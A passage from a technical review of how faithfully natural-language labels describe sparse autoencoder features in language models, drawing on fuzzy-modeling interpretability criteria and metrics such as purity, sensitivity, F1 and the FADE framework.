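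Coverage in its original form requires only that every text activate at least one feature, which a dictionary of many thousands of features achieves almost automatically. The version in the table is stricter, but it still permits absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. If a "poodle" feature fires on texts about poodles and a "dog" feature doesn't, each of those texts still has a fitting label, so coverage holds. Relation preservation fails, because "dog" is the more general word and its feature should fire wherever the "poodle" feature does. Detecting absorption therefore requires a test of relation preservation.

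The limit on rules firing at once resembles the sparsity that SAE designers train for, but the numbers differ greatly. If 1% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 fire on one input, that is about 160 features, compared with two rules in the heating example. Rewriting a label also can't change sparsity, which is a property of the SAE. It can change description length, but keeping a label short can make it less faithful. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the fully accurate label is also the longest.

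### Objections to the transfer

The most obvious difficulty is that texts have no natural order. Convexity is about values that lie between other values, and no text lies between a recipe and a court ruling in the way that 10 °C lies between 5 °C and 15 °C. One could move from texts to the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers and do have points in between. There, however, convexity holds automatically for a standard SAE feature. Its activation is ReLU(w · x + b), where w is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and b its bias. If y lies on the straight line between states x and z, then w · y + b lies between the values at the two ends, so the activation at y is never below the smaller of the two. Every such feature passes, whatever its label says, so the test is useless. (SAEs that keep only the K largest activations can break the rule, because a feature may lose its place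 to a competitor halfway along, but that has nothing to do with the label either.)

A usable substitute needs an order that comes from the label. Raters or a judge can rank texts by how well they fit the label, and we can then check that activation does not fall as fit improves. We can also rank texts by activation and check that the label fits at middle strengths as well as at the top. Either check detects the kind of gap that convexity rules out on a temperature scale. Bodenhofer and Bauer's derivation does not apply to either check, because it depends on words such as "at least" and "at most" that make sense only on a scale. The "mealtime" exception does carry over to labels that name two unrelated triggers.

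A second objection is that a fuzzy designer can move the set behind a word like "warm" back if it drifts, whereas a labeller has to take the feature as it is and can change only the words. Destercke and colleagues replaced the many bell curves with a few triangular sets whose memberships add up to 1. Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues group data so that the resulting sets are suitable for naming. The neuro-fuzzy method of Khaled and colleagues alternates between a training step that improves accuracy and one that moves neighbouring sets towards a target separation. In tests on nine datasets, it reached the target with competitive accuracy.

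This objection is correct, and it changes how the constraints can be used. Fuzzy designers follow them when building a set, but labellers can only use them as tests. When a label fails, the labeller can either find a better one or admit that no short label fits. Labellers do have more freedom in their choice of words, because they can use any phrase, including lists and exceptions, while a fuzzy designer usually works with a small fixed vocabulary such as "low", "medium" and "high". The people who train SAEs can also reshape features by changing the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary, although the standard training objective contains nothing about words.

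The limit of about nine terms applies to the words for one variable, which a user has to remember together in order to know what "warm" excludes. It doesn't carry over to a dictionary of 16,384 features, because the dictionary has no variables in this sense and people search it instead of memorising it. Mencar's extension of the limit to rules and whole models doesn't carry over either. The limit is still useful as advice about presentation. If a researcher explains one of a model's answers by listing the features behind it, a list of five is easier to take in than a list of 160. The length of the list affects how readable the explanation is, but not whether the labels are faithful.

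### Is fuzzy interpretability itself a myth?

A more radical objection is that the constraints never worked in fuzzy modeling itself. In the section "The myth of interpretability" of *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, Hüllermeier (2015) argues that fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models and often less so. He works on fuzzy methods himself and accuses his colleagues of equating "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable".

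His first reason is that people do not always find rules easier to understand than formulas. Medical researchers like logistic regression because each parameter measures how strongly one factor, such as smoking, affects the outcome. An accurate rule system may also need hundreds of rules, too many for anyone to take in. Fuzzy sets learned from data depend on the sample, so they match the ordinary meaning of a word "at best by chance". For example, the ages of a population don't fall into three clusters for young, middle-aged and old. Readers may learn little even from a well-chosen word. In a dataset on iris flowers, only a botanist would understand "petal length is medium", but anyone can understand "petal length between 3.5 and 5.1".

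These reasons stem from a change in the human's role. An expert who writes rules naturally understands them. When an algorithm writes them, the human becomes a consumer of the rules, and Hüllermeier sees no ground for assuming that the understanding carries over. He accepts that fuzzy logic can help to build interpretable models, and he acknowledges interesting work on the subject. But he argues that interpretability needs evidence, and that the proper evidence, careful inspection of a learned model, is almost never given. He considers numerical interpretability measures a poor replacement because they suggest an objectivity that the subject doesn't allow.

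Nearly all of this applies to feature labels, and some of it applies more strongly. Readers of labels get the feature from one algorithm and the words from another. A label written from 40 excerpts depends on the sample, just as a learned fuzzy set does. Silva and colleagues describe an older test for learned dimensions of word meaning that illustrates the problem. Raters see a dimension's five top words and one intruder, and have to spot the intruder. For instance, they might see "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet" with "quickly". Success shows that the top words have something in common that a person could name, but leaves open whether the name fits the rest of the dimension.

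The critique relies on cointension as a standard, since to complain that a learned set has nothing to do with "middle-aged" is to say that the word and the set are not cointensive. Hüllermeier attacks the inference from "this model uses words" to "this model is understandable", and the shifted temperature scale shows that the inference fails even when the sets are well formed. Constraints can still be used to find faults, because a violated constraint is informative in any field. But the critique does invalidate the single index of interpretability used in fuzzy practice, and adding up the rows of the table into one score for labels would repeat that mistake.

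Instructing a labelling model to be concise and to summarise pushes it towards the equivalent of "medium" in the iris example. "Prohibitions" is a neater label than "the word stop after don't or won't", but with the second, the reader knows exactly which texts to try and can much more easily find out if the label is wrong.

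## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Cointension requires a label and its feature to pick out the same inputs, so the first criterion is that purity and sensitivity must both be high. A label that is too narrow lowers purity because the feature also activates on inputs the label leaves out, and one that is too broad lowers sensitivity because it covers inputs that don't activate the feature.

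The two errors have different consequences. Suppose an engineer uses a feature labelled "harmful requests", an example from Tian and colleagues, as an alarm. If the label is too narrow, the alarm also goes off for other things, which the engineer can discover by reading the conversations that set it off. If the label is too broad, the alarm misses some harmful requests. This error is much harder to discover because nobody reads the conversations the alarm misses.

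### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to show why a score has to reflect both quantities. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a hypothetical neuron fires on the first three.

| Label | Pictures that fit | Purity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
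| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for the Jaccard index, which designers of fuzzy systems use. For "dog", two pictures are in the overlap and three are in the union, so the IoU is 2/3.

Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. Its purity is the same as that of "animal", and its sensitivity is the same as that of "dog" and "cat". The label "things" would get perfect purity for every neuron, and a label that names a single input that fires the neuron would get perfect sensitivity.

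Many studies nevertheless measured only purity. Researchers showed people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits them. This takes little work, because nobody has to look at the far larger number of inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters whose score would reliably detect both errors.

### Scores as comparisons of two lists

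Oikarinen and colleagues rewrite the scores in one format so that they can be compared. The activation vector a lists the feature's activation on each input, and the concept vector c lists how well each input fits the label. A score is a formula that compares a with c. In simulation, c holds the activations that the judge predicts, and the formula is correlation. In the studies with human raters, c holds the share of raters who see the concept in each input, and the formula is purity.

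Nineteen published methods fit this format. They differ in the formula, in where c comes from (people, an annotated dataset, a judge model or a text generator), in whether an entry stands for a token or a whole input, and in which inputs they use. Separating these choices lets researchers change the formula and keep the rest the same.

Suppose a and c contain only zeros and ones. Write |a| for the number of inputs that fire the feature, |c| for the number that fit the label, and a·c for the number that do both. Then

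purity = a·c / |a|

sensitivity = a·c / |c|

F1 = 2 a·c / (|a| + |c|)

IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

cosine similarity = a·c / √(|a| × |c|)

F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and sensitivity, and cosine similarity is their geometric mean, so a low value of either lowers both scores. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

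AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is useful when c is graded. One first counts only the best-fitting inputs as covered by the label, then lowers the threshold step by step to cover more of the firing inputs. AUPRC is the average sensitivity over these steps, weighted by how much purity each step adds.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

A correct label should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests to check whether scoring formulas meet this requirement. The missing-labels test starts with a correct concept vector and sets each of its ones to zero with probability one half. If the original label was perfect, purity falls to about 0.5, much as it does when "pet" is narrowed to "dog". The extra-labels test adds randomly chosen inputs until the concept vector has about twice as many ones. Sensitivity then falls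 to about 0.5, as it does when "pet" is broadened to "animal".

A metric detects the damage if its score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the two tests. One version used real neurons from vision and language models in eight settings. The other used simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, with firing rates ranging from one in two inputs to one in 10,000. Five of the 18 metrics passed.

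| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU, F1 |
| Failed with missing labels | sensitivity, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed with extra labels | purity, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both | accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation, Spearman correlation on top-and-random samples |
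| Borderline | weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the probability that a random input on which the feature fires fits the label better than a random input on which it doesn't. The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of a and c. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on inputs that don't.

Purity and sensitivity fail because each ignores one of the errors. Most of the other failures come from rarity. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction γ of n inputs and its label is perfect, so that balanced accuracy is 1. Doubling the label's coverage adds nγ wrong predictions, but they are spread over n(1 − γ) silent inputs. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by only

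½ × γ / (1 − γ)

This is 0.056 if the feature fires on a tenth of inputs and 0.0005 if it fires on one in a thousand, which is too small to notice. Plain accuracy has a similar weakness. When a feature is rare, nearly every input neither activates it nor fits the label, and all of those inputs count as correct predictions. F1 leaves them out, so it falls from 1 to 0.67 no matter how rare the feature is.

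Real labels may not go wrong at random. Someone who writes "animal" for "pet" adds bears and monkeys, not arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories.

They also compared the metrics on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, purity 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. Neurons in hidden layers may behave differently. Passing both tests also doesn't make a metric good, since cosine similarity passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

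### A feature that fires once in 10,000 inputs

SAE features are often rare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of a million inputs, and its label fits all 100 but also fits 1% of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999 inputs. The feature then fires on only 100 of the 10,099 inputs that fit the label, so the label is wrong for about 99% of them.

| Score | Value for this label |
|---|---|
| Purity | 1 |
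| Sensitivity | 0.0099 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.995 |
| AUC | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.020 |
| IoU | 0.0099 |
| AUPRC | 0.0099 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.10 |

A perfect label would score 1 on every row. This label falls short of that by 0.005 on balanced accuracy and by 0.90 on correlation.

Changing the formula doesn't help if the sample stays the same. A typical detection test uses 100 firing inputs and 100 random silent ones, and on average one of the silent inputs will fit this label. If exactly one does, the correlation within the sample is 0.99. Firing inputs make up half of the sample but a tiny share of the data, which is also why correlation fails the extra-labels test on top-and-random samples.

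A researcher can correct for this by weighting each sampled silent input by the number of silent inputs it represents, here 9,999. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 sampled silent inputs fits the label, in which case the estimated sensitivity is 1. If one fits, the estimate is 0.01. Detecting subtler errors requires far larger samples. If the label fit only 100 silent inputs in the million, so that sensitivity was 0.5, a researcher would need about 30,000 random silent inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

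Large random samples also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of silent inputs as fitting, a perfect label for this feature appears to have a sensitivity of 1%. Real judges may well be less accurate. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, used as a rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93.4% of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept. It is therefore more practical to test the label on texts that are likely to fit it but might not fire the feature.

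### FADE's four measures

FADE, the evaluation framework of Puri and colleagues, uses texts written from the label, natural texts and steering. The researchers pick some natural texts with the highest activations and some with lower activations. A judge rates each text 0 if it doesn't express the concept, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1.

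| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | absolute value of 2p − 1 | texts written from the label with random natural texts |
| Responsiveness | absolute value of 2p − 1 | natural texts rated 2 with natural texts rated 0 |
| Purity | Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) h_j | the same rated texts at every activation threshold j |
| Faithfulness | (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if negative | the model's output with the feature steered and with it set to zero |

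In the first two rows, p is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. In the third, h_j is the share of texts above threshold j that fit the label, and r_j is the share of all fitting texts that are above that threshold. For example, if three of five rated texts fit the label, and they have the highest, second-highest and fourth-highest activations, purity is ⅓ × (1 + 1 + ¾) = 0.92. The fourth row is the steering score from the first section.

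FADE's first three measures correspond to metrics among the 18. Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of inverse AUC, which fails the missing-labels test but passes the extra-labels test. Purity is inverse AUPRC, which is one of the borderline cases.

Using several measures helps catch errors such as labeling the feature for "under someone's belt" as "belt". Of the three measures that concern the input claim, only clarity reveals this error. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt", and few other texts in the sample do. Clarity is low because a model writing texts about belts doesn't usually produce the idiom.

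This pattern is common among SAE features. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The SAE features had higher average purity than the neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). A cluster of SAE features had low clarity but moderate to high purity and responsiveness, and Puri and colleagues concluded that the labels for these features are close to the right concept but not precise enough. SAEs seem to have reduced the problem of features with several triggers but made precise labels harder to write. Using a better model to write the labels helps only partly, with clarity rising from 0.39 for the smallest Llama model to 0.61 for GPT-4o.

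A label can have a high simulation score and still be too narrow. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model fine-tuned to produce labels with high simulation scores. Many of these labels scored high on simulation but had low purity, meaning that the neuron also activated strongly on text the label didn't describe. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score therefore favoured labels that described only one of the several things that activate a neuron.

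The faithfulness measure tests a label's description of how the feature affects the output, so it can't detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Labels written from the words that a feature promotes in the output scored highest on faithfulness, at 0.29, against 0.21 for labels written from top-activating examples. Their clarity was much lower (0.38 against 0.57), because the words a feature promotes may have little to do with what activates it. The measure also works poorly for features that suppress a concept, because if the concept is already rare in the output, making it rarer hardly changes the count. It doesn't check whether the steered text still makes sense.

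### Looking for counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) note that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to omit second triggers. They make tests harder by choosing negative sentences that are similar to the ones on which the feature fires, instead of using random text. For the currency feature, these would include "the euro fell", which the label "names of currencies" wrongly covers. Such negatives falsified labels more effectively than earlier tests and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The researchers also split each label into components and refine it step by step, which makes it easier to add a second trigger or a restriction.

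Close negatives can also come from texts on which neighbouring features fire, as EleutherAI had already suggested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The judge gets 50 random texts on which the labelled feature doesn't fire, plus up to 50 on which it doesn't fire but a feature with a similar decoder direction does. Two models write labels, and each judges only the other's.

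Close negatives reveal that a label is too broad only if they include cases the label wrongly covers. For example, texts from neighbouring features will show that "belt" is too broad if one of those features fires on trousers and belts, but the test may miss the error if none does.

Generating texts from the label avoids this dependence and has exposed errors. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose published label was about instructions for web development, but texts written from that label produced no activation. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", and texts written from that label also failed to activate it. That feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit every example the label writer saw, but it also covered a very large number of sentences that don't activate the feature.

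Labels about exact wording can be checked more directly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* used language models to turn some of its labels into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and compared what the patterns found with where the features fired. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it wouldn't work for a label like "sarcasm". But for labels about exact wording, it measures both how far a label is too broad and how far it is too narrow, without needing a judge to rate the texts.

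A thorough search for counterexamples should look for texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label, and texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to track reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text, and they had a language model search for both kinds of counterexample. None of the features they analysed qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Their theoretical analysis suggests this is because reasoning varies a great deal but certain phrases regularly accompany it, so a sparse method can represent the phrases more easily than the reasoning.

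### Sensitivity measured without a label

All of these tests begin with a label, so a failure may come from the label or from the feature. This hardly matters for neurons, because a neuron is part of the model, and a label that doesn't match it is wrong. Tian and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model, and the approximation can be faulty, so in their test a language model imitates a feature's examples without a label.

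Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met two conditions. At least 15 texts in a two-million-token collection had to activate the feature, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it when cut to about ten tokens on either side of the trigger. The second condition ensures that a failure on a short new text isn't just a result of missing context.

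Sensitivity was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the standard interpretability score. About 6% of the well-scored features, 82 in all, fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The true share could be higher, since the two conditions exclude rare features and those that depend on long contexts.

The human check supports the claim that the new texts were fair tests. Raters judged 102 texts, including 62 that the language model had written and that did not activate the feature. They called only one of those 62 unrelated to the feature's real examples. They weren't simply being generous, because they rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

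Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including one meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Puri and colleagues found a similar decline in clarity, their label-based measure, which fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. They suspected that finer concepts are harder to put into words, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues found the decline without using labels.

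Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found one reason why features can stop firing when a text is paraphrased, in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the features that had fired still did. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Many rare features barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last place kept, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. Training the SAE to preserve the ranking across paraphrases raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts.

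This only partly agrees with Tian and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries lowered sensitivity and that allowing more active features raised it. The two teams used different models and different kinds of test text, and the later figures cover only rare features. It is still unclear why sensitivity declines.

### When the label is at fault and when the feature is

If texts written from the label don't activate the feature but texts that imitate the feature's examples do, the label is too broad, and a better one probably exists. The currency feature would show this pattern. Its examples all mention an amount, so imitations would too and would activate the feature, but texts written from the label "names of currencies" often would not. Automatic labels did harm in early trials by Tian and colleagues, which suggests that this fault is common.

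If neither kind of text reliably activates the feature, the feature probably has gaps. Sometimes the gaps follow a rule, as when a more specific feature activates instead in some of the cases (absorption), and a longer label can list the exceptions. No short label will be faithful if the gaps follow no rule.

A third possibility is that the feature follows a precise rule that nobody has noticed. For example, a model that imitates titles containing "Hates" might write titles with "Loves", and a human rater might well call the two indistinguishable. The human check rules out badly written texts, but not a hidden condition that both the raters and the language model overlooked. The evidence from paraphrases is stronger here because it includes a reason for the failure, which is that other features displace the one being tested. Even so, Huang, Jiang and colleagues concede that some rare features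 may track exact wording, which a paraphrase changes.

The collection of texts used to test a label can also hide the label's errors. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a hypothetical feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the collection without "Hello" before it, the label "Tom" gets perfect purity and perfect sensitivity. Oikarinen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. A claim that a label is faithful should therefore name the collection used to test it.

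### Which scores detect a breach

| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top-activating and random texts | Often detects it | Mostly misses it |
| Detection with random silent texts | Detects it | Misses it if the feature is rare |
| Detection with close negatives | Detects it | Detects it if the negatives include the wrongly covered cases |
| Fuzzing | Detects missing tokens | Misses errors about context |
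| Generation, including FADE's clarity | Misses it | Detects it if the texts are varied |
| FADE's purity | Detects it | Mostly misses it |
| Sensitivity without a label | Doesn't test the label | Shows whether the feature itself has gaps |

The generation test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is weaker than it looks in the table, because a label passes even if only one of its five texts activates the feature, as long as no neutral text does.

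No common score reliably detects both errors in rare features, but a pair of scores can. To measure purity, a judge rates whether the texts that activate the feature fit the label. To measure sensitivity, a generator writes texts from the label, and these are tested to see whether they activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this combination, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a version of it in their audit of GPT-2 XL labels. Reporting the two scores separately is better than merging them into F1, because an F1 of 0.5 can come from a label that is too broad or too narrow. The judge also has to see texts from the feature's whole range of activation, since a label can fit all the top-activating texts but few of the weaker ones.

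## Whether a label holds at every strength of firing

Purity averages over all the inputs that fire a feature, so a middling value can come from a label that is roughly right everywhere, or from one that is exactly right for the strongest firings and wrong for the rest. Automated pipelines infer a feature's concept from its highly activating inputs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. This makes the second case likely. Normality, convexity and continuity, which constrain the shape of a single fuzzy set, can be turned into tests for this fault.

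### Testing the top, the middle and the wording

The test for normality measures what share of the texts that fire the feature most strongly are clear instances of the label. A low share means that the strongest firings are about something else or have nothing in common.

Convexity concerns whether the label holds below the feature's strongest activations. The tester sorts the texts that activate the feature by activation strength, divides them into bands and has a judge rate how well the texts in each band fit the label. Fit may decline as activation weakens, since a weak activation is supposed to mean that the text only weakly belongs to the labelled category. The label "dogs" can therefore still hold if the feature fires strongly on dogs and weakly on wolves. But if the feature fires strongly on dogs, moderately on invoices and weakly on puppies, the label fails in the middle band, and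 the feature probably has a second trigger.

A continuity test makes small wording changes to texts that fire the feature and measures how often it still fires. The label determines which changes should leave the feature firing. Changing "forever" to "always" should stop the feature from firing if the label is "the word forever", but should make little difference if the label is "permanence".

The convexity test needs a graded rating, because a yes-or-no judge would count wolves as a miss. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a four-point scale for features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A judge model gave 3 if the label cleanly identified the text that fired the feature, 2 if it was loosely related, 1 if it was only vaguely related or fitted a different part of the passage, and 0 if it was irrelevant. Ratings fell as activations weakened, even though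 the researchers had picked features with straightforward meanings. Their best-known feature, labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", seemed to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" give a false sense of security. It estimated, by eye from the published graph, that this label describes less than 10% of the feature's activations. The estimate would be higher if activations on nearby landmarks counted as partly correct. If most of the weak activations are on landmarks, "San Francisco landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a more faithful label, but broadening the label in this way won't help if they are on unrelated text.

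### A label that fits the top tenth

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts in a collection, and a labelling model that saw only the strongest 40 called it "lighthouses".

| Firing texts, strongest first | Number | Mean activation | Number that fit "lighthouses" | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 100 | 9 | 96 | 0.96 |
| Second tenth | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Third to fifth tenths | 300 | 3 | 15 | 0.05 |
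| Bottom half | 500 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

The label passes the normality test, but its purity is only 136/1,000 = 0.14. Graded purity, which weights each text by its activation, is (864 + 100 + 45 + 5)/2,800 = 0.36.

Scores for this label depend almost entirely on which firing texts the test includes. Suppose the judge correctly marks 99% of the silent texts, and every firing text that fits the label but no others. If the firing texts all come from the top tenth, balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.96 + 0.99) = 0.975. If they come equally from every tenth, it is ½ × (0.136 + 0.99) = 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

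The remedy depends on what the other 864 texts are about. If they mention harbours, piers and sea fog, a broader label such as "the seashore, most strongly lighthouses" may cover nearly all of them, but the new label would need its own sensitivity test. If they have nothing in common, the tester can only limit the original label to strong firings or reject it.

### Top examples depend on the collection

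The texts that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which collection the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran four collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model, and read the ten sentences from each that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one collection would have had a convincing label. On average, they found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

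"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to several causes. The collections of sentences occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from different regions in different collections. Sentences in the same region tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. So a coherent set of top examples is poor evidence that a direction means anything in particular.

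When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections of sentences, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. A label written from the weaker collection then describes a middle band of the neuron's full range, and a label written from the pooled data would miss that band.

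The same researchers also ran a test similar to a convexity test, using word counts instead of a judge. They split each collection into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. They found one for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, but only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four. Some neurons therefore track something across the whole activation range in every collection, but most of the trends do not appear in all four collections.

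A newer method, from *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), uses a model trained to write texts that activate a given direction instead of searching a collection for them. In the paper's test on 512 SAE features, the written texts activated most features about as strongly as the best text in a ten-million-token corpus but failed to activate 11%. This makes the top examples less dependent on a corpus, but a label written from them still describes only what activates the feature most strongly.

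### An audit of 200 published labels

Recent labels often fail even where a feature fires most strongly. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inspected 200 random features from Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 3 models. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels and examples.

| Result of the inspection | Features | Share |
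|---|---|---|
| Top examples show no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

Rewriting the labels of the 155 incoherent features would not help unless the inspectors missed a pattern, which is possible because some patterns are hard to see. For example, the researchers' instructions to a judge model mention the pattern of a digit just before closing parentheses, which is easy to mistake for a feature about the parentheses themselves. For the 22 inaccurate labels, the problem is the wording. The sample comes from one SAE at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, and with only 45 coherent features, the share of bad labels can be estimated only as between about a third and two thirds. Because the inspection covered only top examples, the 23 accurate labels have passed only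 the normality test.

### Labels written from the decoder direction

Meng and colleagues wanted to avoid example texts, which they think lead to superficial labels. Their method gives a language model the feature's decoder direction instead. The model reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:", and at one layer the researchers add the direction to its internal state at the last four positions:

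h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here h is the state at one position, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the states at those positions, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The researchers train the layers above that point to complete the prompt with the feature's label, using up to 48,000 features and their Neuronpedia labels. After training, the model can label a new feature without any texts that activate it.

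The audit had shown that the published labels were unreliable, so a judge model first removed those that were vague or did not match the top examples. The researchers then measured how often new labels agreed with the published ones for features held out of training. With the best version of the model, the labels agreed for 56% of 1,000 features whose published labels had passed the strictest filter, compared with about 1% before training.

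The method clearly learns to produce labels like the published ones, but as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, matching them doesn't show that a label is correct. The published labels are guesses from top examples, and the filter checks them against top examples too. A published label of "lighthouses" can therefore pass the filter and match the new method's label even though it is wrong about most of the feature's firings. The model may also have learned the errors in its training labels. The judge also counts two labels as agreeing if one concept includes the other, so "dog" agrees with "animal" even though they can't both be faithful to the same feature.

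Disagreement between labels is equally hard to interpret. For one feature, the published label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label is "forever". The strongest token in the top examples is always "forever", which favours the new label. Substituting "eternal" or "enduring" for "forever" in those examples would help decide between the labels. If the feature stops firing, the published label is too broad. This tests the label against the feature's activations rather than against another label.

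### Features with several triggers

A label that lists a feature's unrelated triggers can be faithful, as Puri and colleagues accept. Meng and colleagues use a stricter filter that gives a low score to any list that mixes unrelated meanings, even if each example matches an item on the list. That is reasonable for choosing clean training data, but as a test of faithfulness it would reject an accurate label for a feature with unrelated triggers.

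A label that lists several items should meet three conditions. Each item should account for a real share of the firings, because otherwise it only makes the label broader. A text that fits only one item should still make the feature fire. The list should also cover firings that its writer didn't see. If every few new examples require a new item, the list only records the sample and hides the lack of a pattern.

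Testing the list as a whole can hide a bad item. Suppose a feature labelled "chess or public holidays" fires on 5,400 of 6,000 texts about chess and on 20 of 200 texts about public holidays. The whole label has a sensitivity of 5,420/6,200 = 0.87, but "public holidays" alone has a sensitivity of 0.1. The tester would find this low sensitivity only by scoring each item separately. Perhaps the feature fires on only one particular holiday.

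Triggers can also occupy different parts of the activation range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The list "snow or dogs" names both triggers but wrongly suggests that a clear picture of a dog will activate the neuron as strongly as a ski slope. Their labels therefore attach a weight to each concept and predict the activation on an input x as

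s(x) = w₁ P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ P(concept 2 | x) + …

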